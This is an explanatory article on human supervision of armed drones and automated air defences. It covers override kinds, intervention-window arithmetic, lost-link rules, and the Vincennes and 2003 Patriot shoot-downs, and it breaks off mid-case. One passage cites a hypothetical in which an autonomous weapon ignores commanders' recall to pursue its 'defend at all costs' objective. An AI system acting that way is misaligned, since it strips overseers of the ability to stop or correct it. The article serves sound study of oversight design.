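# Human-on-the-loop supervision of armed drones and autonomous military vehicles

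## What it means for a human to be on the loop

An autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Several armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Many are guns and missiles that defend ships and bases against incoming fire, and newer ones include drones, boats and ground vehicles. Often a person, called the supervisor, watches the system as it works and can stop it. This arrangement is usually called "human on the loop", where the loop is the cycle of finding, selecting and attacking a target. An override is any command the supervisor gives to stop, suspend or change what the system is doing.

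### One missile, three arrangements

Most large warships carry a close-in weapon system, an automatic gun or short-range missile launcher that is the last defence against an incoming missile. The most widespread is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that first went to sea in 1980. According to the US Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed them. Against missiles it fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 20 seconds of firing. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for a US Navy research centre, Kunstmann (2025) describes the threat as "seconds from impact" and says the weapon responds faster than a human can react.

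Suppose the radar of a gun like this picks up an anti-ship missile. What follows depends on the role the crew have left for a person. (The three versions here are simplified, and none is the drill of a particular ship.)

With a human in the loop, the software classifies the track as a threat, works out where to aim and turns the gun. The gun does not fire until a sailor at a console looks at the track and presses a key to approve the shot. If the track is a missile and the sailor is still unsure, perhaps because a friendly helicopter is due back about now, the missile reaches the ship without being fired on.

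With a human on the loop, the radar and the software do the same work, but the gun opens fire as soon as the track meets the criteria that the crew chose when they switched the system on. The sailor has the same screen, but pressing the key now holds fire or breaks off the engagement. A sailor who recognises the helicopter in time can save it, but the gun will fire if the sailor is still undecided.

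When a human is out of the loop, the crew activate the system and nobody can intervene afterwards. A ship's gun would fire at a missile, but it would also fire at a helicopter that met its targeting criteria, regardless of what a sailor knew about the helicopter.

Phalanx in its automatic mode is an on-the-loop weapon because it engages targets by itself and the operator can disengage a target with a manual override.

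| Arrangement | The person's part | If the person does nothing | Closest US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects or approves the target | The system holds fire | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Monitors, and can stop the attack | The system attacks | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | Activates the system, then cannot intervene | The system attacks | Autonomous, with no operator supervision |

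### What happens when the person does nothing

The third column of the table matters most. Moving from "in" to "on" the loop changes the default as well as reducing human involvement. An in-the-loop system attacks only if a person approves, while an on-the-loop system attacks unless a person stops it. If distraction, confusion, a second alarm, or a dead radio keeps the person from answering, the first system holds fire and the second attacks.

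Suppose the software flags 100 tracks as hostile, of which 98 are missiles and 2 are friendly aircraft. The sailor always judges correctly but fails to act in time in one case out of ten. In the loop, the sailor leaves about 10 missiles unengaged and never hits a friendly aircraft. On the loop, the gun engages all 98 missiles and fires on an average of 0.2 friendly aircraft. Out of the loop, it would fire on both. For a ship under missile attack, the on-the-loop results are much better than the in-the-loop results, which is roughly why navies accept the arrangement. They would be much worse if the mix of tracks were more like that in a busy civilian air corridor.

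If the same sailor fails nine times in ten because the tracks come too fast, the in-the-loop arrangement leaves about 88 missiles unengaged, and the ship loses most of the gun's protection. On the loop, the gun still engages every missile, but on average 1.8 of the 2 friendly aircraft also come under fire, which is nearly the out-of-the-loop result. As the sailor fails more often, a system that needs consent comes closer to not shooting at all, while a supervised system comes closer to being unsupervised. The second failure is harder to notice from outside because the gun keeps working and the sailor is still at the post.

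The sailor in this example never approves a bad target, but real people do. Requiring approval prevents an attack when the person doesn't respond, but not when they approve a bad target too hastily. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US website on national security, describes a Ukrainian targeting system that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to validate. That is about one every 50 seconds, though a whole staff shares the load. The article raises the concern that exhausted analysts "rubber-stamp" what the software proposes. A person in the loop who approves every target doesn't prevent any bad strikes, so the arrangements can't be ranked by safety from their names alone.

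When communications between a vehicle and its supervisor are cut or too poor to carry commands, a state called lost link, the supervisor can do nothing. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the US Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, if communications failed, not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Losing the link therefore did not count as approval to attack a new target. With an on-the-loop weapon, a lost link prevents the supervisor from stopping an attack, which goes ahead unless the designers have built in some other behaviour.

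### How the arrangements match the US categories

The American categories come from the same directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its 2023 revision defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has chosen. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. The match is fair but loose in several places.

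The Pentagon classes operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons, not as a category between semi-autonomous and autonomous. A company or ministry that says its weapon isn't autonomous because a human supervises it is using the term differently from the Pentagon.

The semi-autonomous category is also wider than the phrase "in the loop" suggests. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank targets, and even time the shot, provided that an operator decides which targets to engage. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on the target by themselves after launch. The operator approves the attack but may be unable to call it off a second later. The power to approve an attack is separate from the power to stop it once it has begun, and a weapon can give its operator either, both or neither.

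The Department of Defense says a "specific target group" can be a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, but not a general class such as a model of tank. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the operator selected. The drones were semi-autonomous at launch and arguably became autonomous in flight, with no change in their software.

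The match between the two vocabularies comes mostly from commentators. As the Pentagon prepared the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Defense Department policy. Two years after the revision, which he had overseen as a Pentagon official, Horowitz (2025) still treated the supposed requirement for a human in the loop as a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The phrase has since entered military doctrine, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026. A revised targeting manual, approved that April, calls current practice "human in the loop", meaning that "a human initiates actions", and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".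 The manual thus describes the reversal of the default in terms of who initiates an action. In the same story, a Pentagon official promises that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", a looser use of the phrase that leaves unclear whether a given weapon waits for a person's approval.

### Autonomy in movement and autonomy in attack

People often confuse a military robot's ability to travel without a driver or pilot with the ability to choose what to attack. A driverless truck that follows the vehicle ahead in a supply convoy has only the first ability and carries no weapon. A drone may take off, hold its course through jamming and land by itself while a person aims and fires all its weapons. Phalanx selects targets and shoots at them by itself, but the crew steers the ship it is mounted on.

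According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a continuous radio link lets a person fly or drive most of today's drones and ground robots, navigate, identify targets and fire weapons. Engineers can hand these tasks to software one at a time, and the order in which they do so matters a great deal legally, though it barely changes how the machine looks. In Ukraine, according to The Cipher Brief, autonomy is used mostly for navigation under jamming, collision avoidance and terminal guidance (steering a weapon through the last part of its approach), and only rarely for independent target selection.

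Terminal guidance is closest to the border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A weapon that steers itself into a vehicle the operator has marked on a screen carries out the strike autonomously, but the US definitions still class it as semi-autonomous because the operator chose the target. If the software loses that vehicle in smoke and locks on to the one beside it, it has in effect selected a target that no person chose.

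The Pentagon draws the same line in Directive 3000.09, which excludes unarmed platforms however autonomous they are. In practice, movement and the use of weapons are not fully separate, because a vehicle that picks its own route also brings its weapon to places that nobody specifically chose, and so has some influence on which targets come into range. Still, the two call for different supervision. A person who supervises a self-driving truck can usually make it safe by stopping it. A supervisor cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air, and an order to halt has no effect on a missile that has already been launched. A statement that a vehicle has a human on the loop is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether that person supervises the vehicle's movement or its use of weapons.

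### One machine, several modes

It is hard to tell with confidence from a weapon's hardware which of these labels applies. For example, the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an "operator on the loop", yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. If so, a weapon designed for on-the-loop supervision has been used with a human in the loop, and the difference lies in software settings and standing orders.

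The US definitions deal poorly with a drone that could choose its own targets but whose users always choose for it. They define an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do and a semi-autonomous one by what it is *intended* to do, so this drone seems to meet both definitions. For approval purposes, the Pentagon counts a weapon with both modes as autonomous. That seems sensible, because a commander under pressure may need only a menu option to switch modes.

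Supervision can also shift in the other direction, some way from "on the loop" towards "out of the loop", without anyone changing a setting. This would happen if the sailor from the missile example had to watch a second console, or if the number of tracks tripled.

### The vocabulary of November 2012

Two documents published within days of each other gave the debate most of its terms. On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. Its full argument appeared in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. *Losing Humanity* defined weapons with a human in, on and out of the loop much as above, and introduced the three categories as a common way of dividing up robotic weapons. On 21 November, the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, which used "human-supervised"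 where the 2023 version uses "operator-supervised".

Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon wanted very different things, but under either definition, a stop button that works too late should not count as supervision. Human Rights Watch counted weapons as "fully autonomous" if they had nobody on the loop, or if their supervision was so limited that they were "effectively out-of-the-loop". The Pentagon's definition of a supervised weapon includes the ability to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons, held a similar view. Human Rights Watch quotes him in a footnote as saying that such weapons should have some form of human override, and that oversight by a "rubber stamp" would not be effective. The next year he co-wrote the best-known legal defence of autonomous weapons.

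It is much harder to say when an override is good enough to give a person real control over an attack, and to say so early enough to matter. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American advocacy group, argues that once a system is in service "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed". If that is even mostly true, designers and buyers determined much of the supervisor's control years earlier, and good training can improve it only to a limited extent.

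## How an override works and how much time it leaves

The supervisor of an armed drone often works at a console many kilometres away. The supervisor has to issue a command to stop, a radio link has to transmit it, and the drone's software has to act on it. Each step takes time and can fail.

### From declared target to stopped attack

For example, a drone might search a stretch of road for military trucks and attack any it finds unless its supervisor objects. Its camera picks up a vehicle. The software compares the image with the target criteria and declares a target, meaning it marks the vehicle for attack.

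The supervisor can stop the attack before it starts only if the software pauses at this point. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a set of recommendations for engineers who build American military drones and robots, calls such a pause a "deterministic checkpoint". A reviewer looks at what the system plans to do and, if the system is supervised, decides whether to step in. Without a checkpoint, the drone begins its attack as soon as it declares the target, and the supervisor learns of the target by watching the attack. The guide uses "operator" only for a person, but the "control entity" that does the reviewing can be a person or a program, so a drone could have checkpoints at every stage without a human reviewing any of them.

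If a person does review the target, the console gives an alert, which the supervisor has to notice, perhaps while looking at another screen. The supervisor then has to judge whether the vehicle really is a truck, whether it is military, and who is standing next to it. The U.S. Army (2020), in its field manual on air and missile defence, explains that this is hard for missile crews because they have little time between detection and engagement, the airspace is crowded, and it is unclear what is flying in it.

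The supervisor also needs the authority to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a general framework for human oversight, lists authority alongside skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and adds that the intervention must be available and workable at that moment. If the supervisor has to call a headquarters first, the drone keeps closing on the truck during the call. The Army has the same problem with permission to fire C-RAM, whose gun is a land-based Phalanx. It delegates these engagements to the lowest level because they cannot wait for approval to come down the chain of command.

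Giving the command also takes a moment, and safeguards against accidental stops make it take longer. The Department of Defense, for example, suggests that a kill switch should require two separate actions in a fixed order, so that nobody triggers it by leaning on it.

The command then travels to the drone by direct radio or through a satellite, the two routes that *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, a chapter in a university textbook on drones, describes. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 km up, needs about a quarter of a second each way for the distance alone, and encryption and processing add to that. On arrival, the drone's software checks that the command comes from its authorised controller and makes sense in its current mode, and rejects it otherwise. These checks keep an enemy from taking over the drone, but they could also reject a genuine order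 to stop, for instance if control has just passed to another station. (The guide's remedy is that the old operator keeps control until the new one has confirmed receiving everything needed.)

Finally, the drone breaks off the attack and reports that it has done so. Until the report arrives, the supervisor can't tell whether the command was lost or the confirmation is late, and may use the remaining seconds to send the command again.

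All this assumes that the drone's software will act on the command. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which it does not. Commanders recall an autonomous unit as a crisis cools, but the system treats the recall as conflicting with its objective to "defend at all costs" and carries on. This can happen only if the recall passes through the same software that weighs objectives. The Department of Defense recommends keeping the abort function separate from the AI software, as a "back door" around anything that would block it, possibly with its own command pathway so that one fault can't disable both the ordinary controls and the abort. A back door also gives attackers another way in, which is presumably why the Department also recommends protection against commands from outsiders.

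It is unclear how firm this promise is. The guide describes autonomous modes as "always revocable by the human operator", but elsewhere it says the operator should be able to abort a mission "if appropriate and feasible". Only the second, weaker statement can be true of a munition with no radio receiver, because it cannot receive an abort command.

### Kinds of override

"Override" covers commands that do very different things.

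| Override | What it stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of one engagement | The automatic attack on one target | Attacks on all other targets, and missiles already fired |
| Cease fire | The firing sequence against a target | Tracking, and missiles already fired |
| Hold fire | Firing, and missiles in flight where possible | Any missile that cannot receive a command |
| Change of mode | Attacks that nobody has approved | Detection and recommendations |
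| Abort of a munition in flight | That munition | The launcher and all other munitions |
| Recall | The mission | The journey home, perhaps with live weapons aboard |
| Change of target criteria | Attacks on whatever no longer fits | Attacks on whatever still fits |

If a missile is already on its way to a friendly helicopter, the U.S. Army order that might save the helicopter is "hold fire". This is an emergency command under which crews must stop firing and also prevent missiles in flight from intercepting, "if technically possible". Under "cease fire", crews stop the firing sequence but let missiles in flight go on to intercept. That order is normally used to keep two launchers from shooting at the same track.

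"Engage hold" is the closest thing in the Army manual to a veto of one engagement. It blocks automatic engagement of a single target while the system otherwise stays in automatic mode. Only two American missile systems have it: THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles, and Patriot, whose crews shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Its main purpose is to avoid firing twice at the same target, but a supervisor with doubts about a target could use it just as well.

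A Patriot crew can also move from on the loop to in the loop by switching from automatic to semiautomatic mode, as it might want to when friendly aircraft are due back. In semiautomatic mode, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the software classifies tracks, queries them for a friendly identification signal and recommends what to do, but a human operator makes the go/no-go decision.

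Commanders can change target criteria for a whole area at once. Under the Army's "weapons free" status, units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a higher order. A commander can therefore stop units from firing at an unidentified aircraft by radioing a change from "free" to "tight", even if no one on the ground has looked at the aircraft. With an automatic weapon, someone must also change the setting.

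An abort in flight can mean that the munition turns away, destroys itself or makes its warhead inert, and these outcomes are not equally safe for people below. A recalled drone needs somewhere to go and enough fuel to get there, so the Department of Defense recommends that operators be able to set alternative recovery points during the mission.

The kind of override probably affects whether anybody uses it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), which concerns automation in general, contrasts the emergency stop with a temporary intervention, during which the system stays active in the background and then resumes. People tend to avoid emergency stops because restarting is slow and costly. On a ship under attack, stopping the defence system could mean losing the ship. A sailor who can veto one doubtful track gives up much less protection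 than one who can only switch off the whole system, and so has less reason to hesitate.

### The intervention window

The time a supervisor has is the intervention window, which runs from the moment the supervisor could first know of an intended attack until the last moment it can be stopped. An override is usable only if

window ≥ link delay + noticing + assessing + acting.

Link delay includes the time the alert takes to reach the operator and the time the command takes to return to the vehicle. All the figures that follow are invented to show how the sum works.

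A missile flies towards a ship at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. The ship's defence system declares it a target at 24 km and has to engage it by 9 km. The missile covers the 15 km in between in 50 seconds, so the supervisor has 50 seconds to override. If link delay, noticing and acting take 10 seconds in total, and assessing takes 20 seconds per target, one target takes 30 seconds. Two that appear together take 50, which just fits. Three would take 70, so the supervisor can check only two of them and the system engages the third unchecked.

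If W is the window, h the overhead and c the time for each assessment, the supervisor can check at most (W − h)/c targets that arrive together. Targets that arrive one after another are easier. If the three missiles come 10 seconds apart, the supervisor must deal with the third by the 70th second and finishes exactly then, but could not finish a fourth in time. The supervisor can keep up indefinitely only if targets come at least 20 seconds apart.

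At 900 metres per second, a missile covers the same 15 km in about 17 seconds, so the supervisor can't complete even one 30-second check. The supervisor has time for one check only if the missile travels at 500 metres per second or less. To leave time for one check at 900 metres per second, the system would have to declare the missile at 36 km instead of 24 km, which the radar may not allow.

Seventeen seconds is still longer than the 10 seconds of overhead, so the supervisor has time to press the button, but not to find out whether the target is a friendly aircraft or a real missile. Pressing it without knowing would save the aircraft if the target is friendly, but would let the missile through if it is not.

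The supervisor also has those 50 seconds only because the system waits until 9 km to fire. If it fired on declaration at 24 km, there would be no window before the shot, and the supervisor would have to stop the interceptor in flight. Navies can lengthen the window by making the system wait, but this reduces the ship's protection, because a ship that fires early may get a second shot if the first one misses.

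Whether a person can supervise an autonomous system directly depends on how fast the target moves, how early the system declares it and how many others arrive with it. The software's own speed doesn't matter if it has to wait before acting anyway. With the same software, the same sailor can supervise the response to one slow missile but not to three fast ones. Liu and Xu (2025) therefore seem too sweeping when they write in *Human-controllable AI*, a review of work on human control, that autonomous systems operate faster than human reaction and are hard to understand, "making direct supervision impossible".

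The calculation is much the same for a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target and explodes. Suppose it identifies a vehicle as a target and starts its dive from 1,500 metres away at 75 metres per second. It will hit the vehicle in 20 seconds, but it is too low to pull out during the last 300 metres, or 4 seconds, so the supervisor has 16 seconds to override it. The supervisor needs 15 seconds: 2 for the link delay, 3 to notice, 8 to assess and 2 to act. That leaves one second to spare, so the override is usable, but it would not be if the link delay doubled to 4 seconds or two munitions dived at once.

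A designer could have the munition declare its target and then circle for 15 seconds before diving. This would extend the override window to 31 seconds, just enough for three checks. In those 15 seconds, however, a truck moving at 15 metres per second would travel 225 metres and might reach a wood or a village. A designer more concerned about hitting the wrong truck than about losing the right one would accept that risk more readily.

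### Limits that need no supervisor

When the window is too short for a check, the only human control left is in the decisions people made before the launch. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study in a civil setting, calls this anticipatory oversight, in which people shape the range of permitted actions before the system runs or between its cycles. For weapons, the main limits are on where, for how long and against what the system may attack.

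Limits on area include no-fire zones, and the Department of Defense recommends physical or software stops that keep a weapon from pointing into them. Some zones have to move during the battle. In one of the department's examples, a self-defence weapon opens fire just after a friendly missile is launched, and the two weapons collide in the air.

Time limits are needed because targets move and situations change. The same guide recommends that a human's authorisation of a target expire after a period that suits the mission. A truck travelling at 15 metres per second could be 9 km away 10 minutes after an operator approved it as a target, with a different vehicle in its place. Under the 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, a system that could not complete an engagement in the time its commander and operator intended had to end the engagement or ask for further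 human input.

Limits on target type vary widely in how many wrong targets they exclude. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes "last mile" autonomy, in which a weapon makes the final selection but only within highly specific parameters that its operators have chosen, and notes that weapons against radars, tanks and ships have worked this way for some time. Limiting a weapon to air-defence radars excludes most wrong targets because few civilian objects emit a similar signal, while limiting it to "trucks" excludes far fewer.

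Limits of this kind work without a link and aren't affected by fatigue. But they reflect only what people knew when they set them, so a no-fire zone around a hospital doesn't protect patients who moved into a school after the zone was set. Where a supervisor is also present, good limits shorten the check. Suppose the ship in the earlier example fires only inside a sector closed to friendly aircraft, and this cuts assessment from 20 seconds to 8. The supervisor can then handle five missiles at 300 metres per second instead of two.

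### When the link is lost

Designers also have to decide beforehand what a vehicle does when it loses its link to the operator. It can return to a set point, wait for the link to come back, disarm, or continue the mission, and some of these can be combined. Waiting is easy for a ground vehicle, which can stop, but an aircraft has to circle and use fuel.

A Department of Defense guide recommends that when communications are unexpectedly lost for a set time, the vehicle should revert to a safe state and the control station should alert the operator immediately. The guide's definition of a "safe state" depends on what the system is doing, and includes "weapons armed" while the system is engaging a target. A drone described as going to a safe state when it loses its link may therefore still attack.

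Missing or conflicting instructions also cause trouble. In one of the guide's examples, nobody has programmed a return point, so the drone flies on until it is out of range. In another, a drone has orders to go home on lost link, but its operator has energised the weapons and commanded it to fire just before the link drops. The guide recommends that drone and weapons default to "the planned or expected state" if communications come back, so the outcome depends on how good the plan is. It also suggests limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid. Orders to fire and orders to stop should have different expiry rules, because an order to fire is dangerous if it arrives two minutes late and an order to stop usually isn't.

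Some designers deliberately have a system continue its mission when it loses its link. *Stop Saying "AI"* describes systems that gain autonomous capabilities in case communications fail. If a drone always returns home when this happens, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the radio. But if a jammed drone continues its attack, the supervisor can no longer stop it.

The length of silence that counts as a lost link can determine whether a munition breaks off its attack in time. The diving munition described earlier has a 16-second intervention window, and its supervisor needs 15 seconds. A 10-second dropout leaves only 6 seconds of working link, so the override fails even though communications return before impact. A rule to break off after 20 seconds without a signal would never operate, because the munition hits its target 20 seconds after the dive begins. With a 3-second limit, a munition that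 loses its link at the start of the dive breaks off 13 seconds before the last point at which it can pull up. If the link is lost more than 13 seconds into the dive, even the 3-second limit expires too late for the munition to pull up. A 3-second limit also makes the munition abandon sound attacks whenever a hill or building blocks the signal for that long.

### What the supervisor has to see

The 2012 directive required an interface that trained operators could readily understand, with traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2021 safety guide recommends that a vehicle report its actual status as well as its commanded status. If a supervisor orders "weapons safe" and the order never arrives, a screen that displays only the last command will show "safe" while the weapon is still armed.

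The display should also show the state of the link, the vehicle's location, power and weapons, any sign of tampering, and whether the vehicle is processing messages. The supervisor should know when a vehicle is acting autonomously, and should always be able to see the latest safety information for every vehicle under control. The Department of Defense recommends putting kill switches in the same place on different systems, making the controls for autonomous functions look clearly different from other controls, and making the most safety-critical actions the easiest to perform. A supervisor who cancels a command should get an acknowledgement.

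To use the intervention window, a supervisor also needs to see which object the system has chosen, why it fit the criteria, and how many seconds remain before a stop command will no longer work. If the stop button stays lit after a munition has passed its pull-out point, the supervisor may spend the last moments on a command that no longer works instead of warning people on the ground, which might have helped. But each item on the screen takes time to read, and in the diving example one extra second of reading uses up the whole margin.

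### Tests with real operators

Engineers can test the mechanical part of an override by sending the command many times in every mode and recording what the vehicle does. The Department of Defense recommends that designs include specific measures for testing the abort, and suggests that several people be able to order a cease-fire during range tests and training. This is sensible on a range, but a successful stop there may come from an extra observer the unit won't have in combat.

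It is harder to establish whether a person will use the override in time, and much of the recent work proposes ways to measure this. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores the time available by how long passes between an action becoming observable and becoming irreversible, which is close to the intervention window. It scores the override as 1 if a designated operator can always abort, 0.5 if the abort depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 0 if there is no way to abort. A drone that can be jammed would score 0.5, though in any particular attack the abort command either arrives or doesn't.

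*SecODD* (2026), a paper on automated defence of computer networks, treats oversight as the probability that a qualified person overrides the system within a time limit, given the system's state at that moment. Its estimates would come from records of how people acknowledged alerts, how often the override channel worked and who was on call. For a weapon, suppose the link works 95 per cent of the time and an alert supervisor responds in time in 80 per cent of cases. If the two are independent, an override succeeds about 76 per cent of the time. They probably aren't independent in war, since an enemy is likely to jam the link during an attack, when the supervisor is also busiest. Estimates based on quiet periods would then be too high.

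Trials with military operators may be some years off, at least in Europe. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) ask whether sensors, AI and operators can exchange information in time. They call on defence agencies to validate the results with real operators. Their plan, which covers military software in general, schedules pilot tests of jamming-resistant links for 2026–2027 and validation under real operational conditions, with people and machines working together, for 2029–2030. Better links will help, but in the diving example the link takes 2 of the 15 seconds and the supervisor takes the other 13.

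## What happened when crews supervised automated air defences

Air defence crews have supervised automatic weapons in combat for decades, and they provide the longest record of how people act in this role when time is short. In the best-documented cases, American crews shot down four aircraft by mistake: an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British and an American jet over Iraq in 2003, and an American jet over the Red Sea in 2024. Some of these crews were supervising a weapon that could fire by itself. In other cases a person decided to shoot. Those cases show how well people judge information from a computer, but they are only indirect evidence of whether people can stop a weapon that fires by itself.

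### What the crew does and what the computer does

Patriot is a US Army missile system used against aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Its crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In either mode, the operator can try to abort a Patriot missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very little at that altitude is friendly or civilian, so it was reasonable to let Safeguard's computer control the battle once a person had authorised it. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft. Hawley calls its software "brittle" there, meaning that it can't reliably handle unusual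 or ambiguous tracks. The automatic mode also has few points at which operators can influence one engagement without taking over the rest.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles and crews needed to respond faster than the semi-automatic mode allowed.

Aegis, the combined radar, computer and missile system on US cruisers and many destroyers, can also operate at different levels of automation. Its crew enter rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, to set which steps it can take without their approval. These steps can include firing. Aegis tracks many objects at once, but it does not recognise aircraft types. In 1988 Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, stressed that identification still required human judgement.

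In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun also fires unless someone stops it. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each incoming rocket will land and does not intercept those heading for open ground, so the software selects the targets even when a soldier approves the launch.

### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Seven minutes later two of the cruiser's missiles destroyed the Airbus, which had about 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) draws on the ship's data tapes, which let investigators compare what Aegis had recorded with what the crew remembered.

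On the tapes, the Airbus climbs steadily to 13,500 feet (about 4,100 metres) and sends a single identification code, a type that both civil and military aircraft use. The captain fired because he believed it was an F-14 fighter descending towards his ship.

The F-14 label came from a separate identification panel on the Vincennes, which sent radio queries and received codes from aircraft transponders. The panel received replies from only one area at a time, and the operator had to move that area by hand to follow an aircraft. The operator selected the Airbus at take-off but left the area over the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there probably replied instead, with a code that US intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The operator announced a possible F-14, and the crew kept that label, although the main Aegis computer never recorded that code for the Airbus.

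The reported descent is harder to explain. When the aircraft was within about 28 km, a petty officer began reporting over the internal circuit that it was losing height, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The investigators suggested that he had mixed up range and altitude, or that he had read out ranges and others had taken them for altitudes. Two Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress who is sure of a story unconsciously bends new information to fit it. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. The captain could not see the error on the large screens he was using, because they did not display altitude in real time.

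The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the possible threat and deciding to fire. For most of that time he was watching the gunboats. He had already turned down his adviser's request to shoot when the aircraft was 37 km away. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. The investigators concluded that only about 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report that the aircraft was descending and the decision to fire.

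This was human-in-the-loop control, because the missiles could launch only after the captain turned a firing key and a sailor pressed a button to authorise the launch. One officer objected, standing up to call out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. There was little chance to reverse the decision after launch, since the Airbus took only about 20 seconds to fly from roughly 10 nautical miles away at launch to 8 at impact.

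The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. The usual lesson of the case, that the computer was right and the crew was wrong, holds for the aircraft's altitude and transponder code, but the computer could not tell an Airbus from a fighter. If the crew had set Aegis to engage any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within 37 km, the system would have fired earlier than the captain did.

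The equipment also made the crew's mistakes more likely. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software contributed to this accident and to the Patriot accidents of 2003. The investigators' recommendations fit that view, since they asked the Navy to consider making the identification panel follow the selected aircraft automatically and showing altitude on the large screens.

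Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. The silence was weak evidence, though, because an airliner could not be expected to hear warnings on the military frequency, and the investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civil one.

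About 33 km away, the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat because of its altitude, its lack of radar emissions and its path relative to his ship. Two of his sailors recalled identifying it as a regular flight for pilgrims. They said they had told an officer, who did not remember hearing it. The comparison is not entirely fair to the Vincennes, because the aircraft was heading towards that ship. The Vincennes was also firing at gunboats, had a jammed gun and was turning so sharply that books fell off the desks. Still, the captain's judgement shows that a crew could reach the right answer with the information available that morning.

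### Two Patriot shoot-downs in 2003

The 1991 war left the Army very confident in Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that wrong classifications caused near-misses with friendly aircraft. In a 1992 paper that he did not publish at the time, he warned against relying on the automatic mode, but the Army later cut its crews' experience and training.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to engage such a missile in self-defence, and a crew that believes one is coming at its own radar has a strong reason not to delay. Hawley's account of what changed afterwards implies that the battery was in automatic mode, though he does not say so outright.

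After this, commanders wanted someone to check before anything fired. They left the units in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the software could select a target but could not shoot until somebody made a launcher ready. They had in effect used a switch meant for something else to turn an on-the-loop weapon into an in-the-loop one.

The arrangement failed when radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who directed the battle from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare. But their units were still in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker and picked up a US Navy F/A-18.

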